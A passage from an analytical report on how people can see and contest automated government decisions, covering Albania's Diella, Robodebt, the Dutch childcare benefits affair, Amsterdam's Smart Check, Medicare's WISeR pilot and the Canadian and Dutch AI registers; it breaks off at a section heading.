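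The government has not announced any tender that Diella has decided, and Rama's account suggests that there are none. In a 2026 speech on the next year's budget, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said that Albania was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system and that Diella was still "preparing" to offer algorithms for each stage. According to Rama, Diella will draw on more than 40 public registers to keep a virtual file on every business, so that companies no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. He said it will also supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the setting of price limits and the evaluation of offers. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027. The government now says that people will make the decisions, which gives Diella a much smaller role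 than Rama announced in 2025.

The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable. But as of August 2026, it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). A company preparing a bid therefore knows what tasks are planned for Diella but not the criteria it will use. Much of the public dispute has been over Diella's appearance. An actor sued the government, alleging that it used her face and voice without permission, which the government denies.

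Rama cited figures as evidence that Albanian procurement is improving. Direct negotiations without competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and 23% of contracts in 2025 had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If the figures are right, the improvement is real, but it came before Diella had any part in judging tenders.

### The case against the agency

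Prosecutors allege that senior officials at AKSHI rigged tenders for a criminal group and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews, summarizing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reports that authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reports that prosecutors accuse two businessmen of setting up the group and using violence and hostage-taking. One of them was arrested in August 2026, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026).

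None of the accused had been indicted by that month. The agency's former director was still under investigation on November 3, 2026, when she reported to prosecutors under a court order. The High Court had earlier released her from house arrest, but she may not leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

The allegations matter because AKSHI controls Diella, as Koha notes. They are not evidence that anyone tampered with the chatbot, and the contract to develop it is not among the tenders under suspicion. Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation, but the people who write its instructions can still be bribed or intimidated. An official could favour one bidder by adding a line to the prompt, which would be easier to hide than pressuring an evaluation committee unless someone outside the agency kept a copy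 of every version.

The allegations also include conduct that software could not detect by reading bids. Prosecutors suspect that members of the group kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. An appeal withdrawn under threat would look voluntary in the procurement records.

### How these cases came to light

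The two American cases can't show how often officials misuse language models in this way, because people leak documents and file lawsuits when something has gone badly wrong. An office that used a similar model carefully, discarded most of its flags and explained the rest to contractors would have given people no reason to do either. Failures that nobody leaked are also missing, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the headlines suggest. Diella became famous for its title, but so far its case is evidence only of what was promised.

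The reporting on each case is also selective. ProPublica documented about 1,100 wrong contract values but did not estimate how many of the 2,000 flags were wrong, and the ceiling lifts may be among the worst examples. The tool's precision would be hard to measure anyway. An investigator can establish whether a benefit claim was fraudulent, but whether a contract is "munchable" depends on what the person asking wants to cut, so two experts could read the entire contract and still disagree.

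A single well-documented case can still disprove a general claim. The grants case shows that officials can adopt a model's answers on a large scale without checking them, so a final signature does not prove that anyone reviewed the decision. The veterans' case shows that even Congress may not know what results a prompt produced after the prompt is published.

### Reading a prompt as a rule

A prompt is much easier to read than ordinary code or a neural network's weights. Anyone can understand and object to an instruction to spare contracts for direct patient care. The experts who criticized Lavingia's prompt mostly applied common sense about hospitals, for example, that nurses can't work without maintenance and internet access.

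The veterans' contracts also provide a rough test of whether a reader can predict a model's answer from its prompt. The result for the internet contract was predictable, since the instructions favoured cutting services that were far from patients or that staff could take over. But someone who knew what the ceiling lifts were for would have wrongly expected the model to spare them, because Lavingia's instructions protected critical medical equipment. ProPublica found that the model also flagged many auditing and compliance contracts despite the instructions. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, noted that the passage on these contracts told the model to "distinguish" between two types of service without saying which to save and which to cut. Nobody could have predicted the $34 million values from an instruction to extract the "total contract value".

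So a reader also needs the text the model received and the answer it gave. The model's written justification helps, but the experiments that Kleinberg and colleagues describe would be a better guide. For example, an investigator could give the model the opening of the ceiling-lift contract 20 times, then the whole contract 20 times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If it flagged the opening 19 times and the whole contract twice, that would be strong evidence that the cut-off caused the flag. If it flagged the whole contract 19 times as well, the next step would be to remove the line about soft services and try again.

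These experiments require the same version of the model, since a newer one may answer the same prompt differently. The model Lavingia used was already out of date in 2025, and companies eventually withdraw old models.

| What a reader needs | Veterans' contracts | Humanities grants | Diella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | On the engineer's GitHub page | Released through the lawsuit | Not published |
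| Text the model read | Opening of each contract, from a source | Short grant descriptions, in court exhibits | No tenders judged yet |
| The model's answers | From a source | Spreadsheets, through the lawsuit | None yet |
| What officials did with them | Department describes reviews but has not shown the records | Sworn testimony and a court's findings | People will decide, according to the government |

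Storing these records would take little space. The first 10,000 characters of all 76,000 VA contracts total 760 million characters, which would fit on an ordinary memory stick. The department could have given each contractor the passage the model read, the verdict and the name of the official who confirmed it, without revealing anything about other firms.

Publishing the prompt in advance carries more risk. A contractor who knew that the model read only the first 2,500 words and spared direct patient care could put that phrase on the first page of the next contract without changing the service. Some of the people who wrote to Lavingia were already trying to protect their contracts. This risk justifies delaying publication only until the review is over. Once the department has cancelled a contract, the firm can no longer rewrite the opening pages, and it needs to know what the model read in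 order to dispute the decision.

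## Inquiries and reviews of automated claims decisions

People who claim benefits or medical cover rarely have national associations to sue for them, as the scholars who lost humanities grants did, and it has often taken official inquiries to establish what happened to claimants. Robodebt in Australia and the Dutch childcare benefits affair are over, though both governments were still dealing with compensation in 2025. Amsterdam built Smart Check partly to avoid repeating the Dutch affair, and dropped it after a pilot. WISeR, which is used to decide whether the US Medicare programme will pay for certain treatments, is running now.

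### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, pays working-age benefits every fortnight, and claimants report what they earned in that period. The tax office usually records the total an employer paid someone over a year. Centrelink staff had long compared the two records and investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. In 2015 the government approved a plan to automate this work, and by late 2016 the system was starting as many as 20,000 reviews a week.

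When the tax office's annual figure was higher than the income a claimant had reported, the system sent a letter asking the person to check the figure online. If the person accepted it or did not reply, the system used a fixed rule, with no machine learning, to spread the figure evenly over the period of employment and recalculate the benefit.

Take someone who earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13:

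average = (13 × 2,000 + 13 × 0) / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 (the real rates were different). The person claimed only in the 13 fortnights without work and correctly received A$7,800. But the program credits them with A$1,000 of income in each of those fortnights, which reduces the entitlement to:

600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$175

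The person therefore appears to have received A$425 too much 13 times, a debt of A$5,525, when they owe nothing. Centrelink added a 10% recovery fee to some debts, which would bring this one to A$6,077.50.

Averaging is accurate for people whose pay hardly varies. But many people claim benefits because their work is irregular, and their fortnightly earnings can't be calculated from an annual total. A total of A$26,000 could have been earned evenly over 26 fortnights or entirely in 13 of them.

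When Centrelink saw two figures that disagreed, it left claimants to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. The early letters asked people to confirm or update their income, but did not explain that if they confirmed a correct annual total, the program would average it. Anyone who knew that rule could have found the fault with simple arithmetic. The letters also left out the phone number of the team handling the reviews.

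In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging in this way would not be lawful without new legislation. Claimants, journalists and volunteers began publicizing false debts in December 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department neither appealed against his rulings nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped only one claimant. The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato, a claimant represented by Victoria Legal Aid, was not valid. By then the government had raised about A$1.76 billion of unlawful debts against some 433,000 people.

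The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which could compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible when it began, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about the need for legislation, a finding he rejected. She also found that the departments involved had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's 2017 report had criticized the letters without ruling on whether the debts were lawful. Although the Ombudsman had a legal right to ask for documents, it did not get a true picture of the scheme.

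In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$720 million, and a class action settlement that year added A$112 million. Evidence from the Royal Commission prompted claimants to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million more. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

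### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 until 2020 it used a model that learned from correct and incorrect past applications and gave each new one a risk score between 0 and 1. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The newspaper Trouw reported in 2021 that the model had also singled out people on low incomes.

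In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of a second nationality for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens when it should have deleted them. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials who checked high-scoring applications received no information about what had raised the score. The parents did not see the score.

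The model accounts for only part of the harm. A fraud team also singled out whole groups of families because they used a particular childcare agency, including about 300 parents who used one in Eindhoven. When the tax authority found a fault in a file, it applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, which the highest administrative court approved until 2019. If parents received €12,000 for the year and had to contribute €1,000 themselves but could prove only €900 of it, the authority could reclaim the entire €12,000.

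Parents learned very little about any of this. The tax authority asked them for documents, which many had already sent, and then stopped or reclaimed the benefit without saying which document was missing or wrong. It denied repayment plans to parents whom officials had labelled as acting deliberately or with gross negligence, often without explaining the label. Some parents who asked for their files in 2019 received pages that were almost completely blacked out, which in Heald's terms was only nominal transparency. The minister responsible, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019.

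Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for the Eindhoven parents, began fighting the tax authority in court in 2014. The National Ombudsman criticized the authority's treatment of the parents in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but her memo did not become public until 2020. Reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions from 2018 on.

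A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. It found that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also blamed ministers, the courts and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned a month later. The committee concentrated on the law and on who had known what, while the Data Protection Authority examined the risk model, so both reports are needed to understand how a family could be selected and then ruined. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that something similar could happen again.

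The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim, and by 2025 it had recognized more than 40,000. Many still had claims for further losses under review. The government stopped using SyRI, a separate system for finding welfare fraud, after a court ruled against it in 2020.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes in designing a model to flag welfare applications worth investigating. The city gave reporters unusual access to its work, and Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the results in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI*, an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw.

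Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and whether they had received benefits before. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid facts such as postcodes that could stand in for them. They chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine, which computes a separate contribution for each characteristic and adds them up. In an invented example, an applicant starts from a base of −1.0, an earlier problem with benefits adds 0.6, and savings close to the legal limit add 0.9:

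total = −1.0 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.5

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 62%

Without the savings, the total would be −0.4 and the probability 40%. An official can therefore see how much the savings mattered, and an applicant with the same information could check whether the savings figure was right.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from cases that officials had already found suspicious. Tests showed that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, even though nationality was not an input. The developers responded by giving some training cases more weight than others. Suppose the records contain 500 investigations of Dutch applicants, 200 of which found a problem, and 500 of other applicants, 300 of which did. Counting each problem case as 1.25 cases in the Dutch group and 0.83 in the other gives both groups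 250 problem cases, and the clean cases get the opposite weights. Both groups then have the same rate of problems in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to penalize characteristics that are common in one of them.

In tests on past data, this removed most of the gap. In 2023 the city tried the model for three months on about 1,600 real applications, and the bias changed direction. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. The city had wanted to investigate fewer people more accurately, but the model flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was no better at finding problems. With so few applications, some of the change in bias could be due to chance, but the model still performed poorly overall. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000. A council of benefit claimants that advises the city had opposed it from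 early on, and questioned whether welfare applicants should face this kind of suspicion at all.

Amsterdam found the faults in Smart Check within months, before the model could cause large-scale harm, because the city had decided in advance what to measure. The model was legible enough for the city to reject it, but the applications then went back to caseworkers, whom nobody can test in the way Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

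### WISeR: asking Medicare first

Medicare insures Americans aged 65 and over and some disabled people. In traditional Medicare, doctors usually treat the patient and then send the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calculates that prior authorization, or approval in advance, applied to fewer than 1% of claims in fiscal year 2023. WISeR extends it to treatments including epidural steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The pilot began in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, which together have 6.4 million Medicare beneficiaries.

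The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of the pilot, chose treatments it considers low-value or prone to fraud. It has some grounds for this. The health department's inspector general warned in 2025 that Medicare spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). But Abe Sutton, who runs the pilot, accepts that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse.

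CMS hired one technology company for each state. A GAO legal decision from May 2026 describes the procedure. A doctor can send a request and medical records to the company, directly or through the regional contractor that pays Medicare bills. The company then issues a "provisional affirmation", which generally means Medicare will pay, or a "non-affirmation", which means it will not. After a non-affirmation, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician. A doctor can also skip the request and treat the patient, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

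According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. A patient whose request the company refused therefore has nothing to appeal until a doctor is willing to treat them without expecting Medicare to pay. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the doctor must first warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not cover the treatment. Patients who cannot risk the bill cannot appeal, and depend on their doctor's office to keep resubmitting the request.

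### Who makes the refusal

CMS's main published answer to critics is that a licensed clinician, "not a machine", will make any recommendation to refuse. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the clinician's task somewhat differently, as a review "to confirm the request does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". Confirming a result that the software has already proposed is different from reading a file and reaching a decision. CMS has not published how long these reviews take or how often clinicians overrule the software, both of which Caputo's dossier would include.

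The little evidence available is mixed. In Texas, companies approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Washington Post figures cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first, or 58%. If software made the initial decisions, the physicians did not simply endorse them. But the figures cover one state for a short period and do not show whether physicians examined the remaining 16 as carefully.

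Doctors suspect that software caused some of the refusals. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the reviewer refused the request because of numbness. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Both language models and hurried people make mistakes like these. The head of Humata Health, which handles requests in Oklahoma, said he had not heard of any such AI errors. Rerunning the Oklahoma file through the same version of the software would probably show whether the software was responsible, but Webb cannot do that.

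An engineer at one of the companies told Think Global Health that the AI performs much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades, and that CMS employees make the final decisions. CMS says the companies' own clinicians make them. According to GAO, the regional contractor formally refuses the claim but follows the company's decision. A patient trying to find out who refused a treatment could therefore get three answers.

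### Paying for refusals

CMS normally pays its regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims. In WISeR, it pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse treatment. For an advance refusal, CMS takes the average amount Medicare spends on the treatment in that region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and a quality adjustment. It pays only once per patient and treatment, and pays nothing if the company reverses the refusal when the doctor resubmits or if an appeal succeeds. The companies also pay for handling resubmissions.

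These rules make it expensive to refuse a request when the doctor will contest the refusal. They do less to deter wrong refusals that nobody contests, which is why the quality adjustment matters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that obtained CMS's internal guide, found that low quality scores cut payments by only 5–10%.

A simple calculation shows when a cut of that size would deter a company. Suppose a company makes *R* correct refusals and *k* wrong ones that stand, each worth the same payment, and that a poor quality score reduces all its payments by a fraction *d*. Making the wrong refusals pays if:

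(*R* + *k*)(1 − *d*) > *R*, which means *k* > *dR* / (1 − *d*)

With 900 correct refusals and a 10% cut, the company gains from its wrong refusals once more than 100 of them stand. With a 5% cut, the threshold is about 47. The calculation leaves out the cost of resubmissions and CMS's power to withhold all payment or end the contract, which both strengthen the deterrent. It also assumes that CMS detects enough of the wrong refusals to lower the score. The published safeguard is therefore weaker than it sounds unless CMS audits the refusals that nobody challenges, though this does not show that any company refuses care to make money.

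People challenge few refusals in programmes comparable to WISeR. In 2018 the health department's inspector general reported that private Medicare plans overturned 75% of their refusals on appeal, a figure that critics of WISeR often quote. People appealed only about 1% of refusals.

### Delays, blank letters and what doctors were told

CMS expects a decision within three days. According to the *Snapshot Report* from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, decisions at the University of Washington's hospitals took 15 to 20 days on average, and nearly 100 patients were waiting for epidural injections in April 2026. In the report's survey of 16 hospitals in the state, waits for a procedure had grown from about two weeks to between four and eight. Cantwell opposes WISeR, and the hospitals lose money when it refuses a claim, but CMS's own records support the complaints about delay.

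One of the patients was Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman with severe back pain. The company refused his injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. He offered to pay for it himself while he waited, but the provider turned him down. He could walk again after the injection.

CMS's letters to its contractors give a clearer view of the causes. EFF asked for records on January 29, 2026, according to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026), and sued in March. CMS handed over about 1,000 pages that EFF published in September, and the letters followed in October. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes what they contain:

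| Company and state | What CMS wrote about | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients by late February | Blamed a compressed start and technical faults |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and questionable patterns of refusals | No written reply released |
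| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working in February, after an extension | No written reply released |

A blank decision letter is about as illegible as a decision can be, because the doctor learns that something has happened to the request but not why, and so has no reasoning to respond to. The Washington hospitals also reported refusals without clear rationales. Virtix's portal showed updates on a request only to the employee who had submitted it, so the request could stall when that person was on holiday.

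About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. CMS did not delay the launch. The automatic approvals protected Ohio patients from wrong refusals, but doctors there still complained of waiting weeks for the approval number they needed to schedule treatment. Because approval was automatic, early approval figures from Ohio don't measure how well the software judged requests.

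### What the public can count

CMS knew within weeks that its contractors were in trouble, but outsiders had to rely on complaints until the lawsuit produced documents. On June 22, 2026, 31 members of Congress wrote to CMS that it had not released comprehensive data. In the letter, published by the Office of Representative Suzan DelBene (2026), they asked how many requests the companies approved, refused and dismissed in each state, how many refusals people appealed, and how many refused requests were eventually paid. CMS had earlier given the members turnaround times of one to three days. They pointed out that this seemed to measure how fast the company made a decision, not how long the doctor waited for the approval number. The turnaround times could therefore be accurate even if a patient waited a month.

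None of the figures in the letter would be broken down by patients' race, income or disability. In *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, Bair (2026) warns that poorly used prior authorization can create inequities that are "hard to see and harder to reverse". Elzayn and colleagues found the racial gap in tax audits only because they had files on individual taxpayers. Nobody has published an equivalent study of WISeR.

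Think Global Health sent questions to all six companies. Humata and Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, referred the publication to CMS for data, and CMS did not answer. Humata's head supplied one number, which two outlets report differently. Think Global Health reports that the company immediately approves 88% of requests, while KFF Health News reports that it immediately approves 88% of requests when the clinical data support approval. If 80 of every 100 requests had such support, the second version would mean about 70 immediate approvals per 100 requests, not 88.

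According to records EFF obtained, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. A refusal rate cannot show whether the refusals were right, because a careful reviewer would refuse many requests in a field full of fraud.

The best evidence on the effects of CMS's WISeR pilot comes from outside the agency. In a study published in JAMA in October 2026, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with others. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes the study. Epidural injections fell by 7% in the WISeR states and rose by 14% elsewhere. The other targeted treatments fell by 22% in the WISeR states and by 4% elsewhere. Treatments that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change,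 so WISeR probably caused the declines. The records cover all patients, not only those on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

The effect weakened between the first quarter and the second. Some of the early decline may have been delayed treatment, or doctors may have learned which documents the reviewers wanted. The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments would have been wasteful. The study gives overseers a good measure of how much care WISeR prevented, but it does not show whether Edgerly's case was typical of that care.

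### Where Congress stands

Four Democratic senators asked GAO in December 2025 whether CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. The health department argued that the notice launching the pilot was only guidance. GAO disagreed, because the notice imposed new requirements on doctors and could change the outcome of claims. A new review process can alter who gets treatment even if, as CMS still correctly says, the coverage rules have not changed. Caputo has a similar concern about retrained models.

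The ruling let Democrats force a vote on repeal, which the Senate rejected by 50 votes to 46 in July 2026. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines. Opposition to the pilot extends beyond Democrats, however. On June 9 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had unanimously backed a ban on funding WISeR, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Rights Urges Congress to Protect Beneficiary Access to Care*. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot running. The stopgap expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

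CMS says it is not currently considering changes to the list of treatments. A planning document from June 2025 listed possible later additions, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances.

### How long it took to find out

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Smart Check | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Fixed rule | Risk model, fraud team and strict law | Readable risk model | Contractors' AI and clinicians |
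| What the agency saw | Two income figures that disagreed | A score without reasons | Each characteristic's contribution, and test results | Contractors' status reports and complaints |
| What the person was told | To check an income figure | To send documents, often without saying which were lacking | Little in the pilot, though the design was public | Yes or no, sometimes in a blank letter |
| Who exposed the problem | Claimants, a tribunal member, legal aid lawyers | Parents' lawyer, reporters, two members of parliament | The city's own tests | Doctors, hospitals, a records lawsuit |
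| Time from launch to official admission or finding | Over 3 years | About 7 years for the model | Months | Weeks inside CMS, about 9 months in public |

The fixed rule was by far the simplest of the four systems, yet it ran for more than three years. This supports Burrell's point that secrecy can hide a program anyone could understand. Smart Check's readable design helped, but the city learned most from the pilot, and a city could run a similar pilot on a model nobody can read.

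WISeR's problems became public much faster than those in Australia and the Netherlands, partly because the refusals went to hospitals, which send hundreds of requests and can see that refusals are rising or that letters are blank. People who received Robodebt letters each saw only their own case, and many assumed they had made a mistake. Patients in the pilot benefit from their doctors' ability to see these patterns, although doctors also have a financial interest in approval.

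### What inquiries miss

Like leaks and lawsuits, inquiries follow scandals, so they are a poor guide to how often automated decisions go wrong. They also miss errors too small for people to contest. A rule that wrongly took A$20 from each of 400,000 people would cost them A$8 million, but hardly any would hire a lawyer. Inquiries into wrongful refusals also seldom look closely at fraud that got through, and rarely examine how many mistakes staff made before automation. Centrelink staff sometimes averaged incomes by hand before Robodebt, and those debts attracted far less attention.

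Even a powerful inquiry depends on what officials wrote down and kept. Holmes could reconstruct decisions from 2014 because lawyers had put their advice in writing. By the time an inquiry begins, an agency may have retired the model, and a contractor may have replaced its software several times. The Dutch tax authority had retired its model by the time the parliamentary committee reported.

Complaints and appeals have the same bias on a smaller scale, because they leave out people who gave up or paid. CMS could avoid this bias in WISeR, where it has promised to audit the companies' decisions. It would need to take a random sample of refusals, including those that no doctor resubmitted, have independent clinicians judge them without seeing the first decision, and publish the share that were wrong. The members of Congress asked in June when the first audit would be made public.

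## Studies of public registers of government AI

A public register is a published list of the AI systems or algorithms a government uses. It should let people see those systems while they are still running, whereas inquiries begin after people have been harmed. The Dutch interior ministry intends its national register for citizens, their advocates, the media and supervisors, as de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues note in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026).

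### What an entry contains

Register entries follow a template. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a German study, lists the sections of the Dutch template as general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. A British record has a plain-language summary for the public and a longer part for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*.

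One entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register covers the registration of new healthcare providers. They fill in a form that goes to the health inspectorate, where "an algorithm based on business rules (a decision tree) helps prioritise new healthcare providers". The entry also gives the algorithm's category ("impactful algorithms"), its status ("in use") and the type of impact assessment (data protection).

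Someone opening a home-care company can learn from this entry that a program helps to rank new providers, that it uses the form they filled in, and that it follows written rules, which the inspectorate should be able to explain. That is enough to ask the inspectorate a sensible question. But an entry only describes the system in general, so the company can't learn from it how high it ranked or which answer led to that rank.

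### 409 Canadian systems

Canada published its first register of AI across the federal government in November 2025, partly to help departments avoid duplicating each other's work. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 systems in the register, which belong to 42 federal bodies.

The four researchers counted the answers in fields such as developer, status and main users. They analyzed the written descriptions with a framework for studying algorithms in government, which covers the algorithm itself, the bureaucracy around it and the judgment left to staff. One researcher marked recurring patterns in the entries, and all four discussed and revised the marks. They also treated what the entries left out as a finding. They did not measure how consistently different people would mark the same entry, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretation. For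 example, they write that "a large subset" of entries indicates uncertainty by calling a system a pilot or an experiment, while others don't mention the possibility of error, but they give no number for either group.

About 86% of the systems in Canada's federal register are for government employees. About 44% were still in development and 39% were in use. Departments built 43% themselves and got 38% from vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. About a fifth of the systems use personal information, and nearly a quarter of the entries don't specify the data used. Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and the register doesn't show whether those missing from it have no AI or haven't reported it.

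A system built for employees can still affect the public. Canada's border agency uses a name-matching tool, Fuzzy Search/SSAName3, to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry includes almost nothing about what officers do with a match, so a traveller can't tell whether a flag requires an officer to search them or is only advisory.

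Another entry describes a model for Employment Insurance, the benefit for people who lose their jobs, as "identifying cases where a recalculation will not result in any change". A claimant can learn from this that a model may have predicted their payment was already right. To know whether to worry, they would also need to know whether staff skip those cases and how often the prediction is wrong.

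Das and colleagues found that the entries describe technical abilities and hoped-for time savings in some detail, but rarely describe how departments train staff to use a system, how its errors show up, or how officials should weigh its output. They conclude that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" and not as something people might contest. The template probably explains part of this. None of the fields that Das and colleagues list covers error rates, human review or appeals, and officials tend to answer only the questions on a form. If so, the government could fix much of the problem by adding fields.

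Leaving out a whole system is more serious. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa files so that officers can decide faster, and lawyers have complained that the refusals became generic. Chinook does not appear in the register, at least under that name. The department maintains that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel and not AI, a distinction that applicants have no reason to care about. IRS managers similarly do not count the formula that ranks tax returns as AI.

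Canada also requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a separate count by Western University's Starling Centre, which found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12.

### What visa applicants could see

One exception is a system that sorts applications for temporary resident visas by complexity. The immigration department has published the system's impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

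The system looks careful on paper. Its model is a decision tree. Reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because people can explain it. The system can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse one. Officers do not see the sorting rules or the system's analysis. This keeps the model from swaying them, but they also could not tell an applicant why a file went into a slower queue.

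The assessment is less informative than its length suggests. Only nine of its 65 questions on risk ask for a written explanation, and the department has not published many of the records behind the answers, such as those on bias testing.

The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums on Canadian immigration in September 2025 and used software to group them by topic. Three of the 42 groups, with about 5% of the posts, dealt specifically with this type of visa, and the researchers read those closely. They found three gaps, which they call asymmetries, between the documents and the posts:

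| Gap | In the official documents | In the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the criteria | A decision tree that is not difficult to interpret | Whether C$1,500 was enough for a four-hour layover |
| Position in the world | The same procedure for everyone, with a check on gender | Whether nationality or a US visa makes a difference |
| Waiting | Moderate, reversible effects, with "little to no impact" on rights | Whether parents could come in time for a birth |

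The paper takes its title from the question about the layover. A man changing planes in Canada on his way to Japan was refused on the grounds that his assets were insufficient for his trip, and a friend asked the forum, "Is this not enough?" Even complete and accurate official documents would not have answered the question, because an officer, not the model, judged his finances. He needed the officer's reasons in his case, such as how much money would have been enough.

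Posters also tried to work out how long they would wait. One wrote that the official estimate had risen from around 210 days to more than 390, and another had received a decision after 270. Sorting makes such estimates harder to use. Suppose 70% of applications are simple and take 30 days, while the rest take 300:

average = 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 300 = 111 days

No applicant waits 111 days, and applicants who don't know their tier can't tell which of the two waits to expect. Das and colleagues argue that the sorting mainly shortens the wait for people who were already low-risk. This is plausible, but their study includes no waiting times by tier.

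The posts are weak evidence about the model. People with smooth applications have less reason to post, Reddit no longer shows deleted posts, and posters rarely mentioned an algorithm. Applicants also shared theories about refusals long before any model sorted their files. The study is stronger evidence that publishing documents about a model doesn't inform applicants when their questions are about something else.

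### The Dutch register

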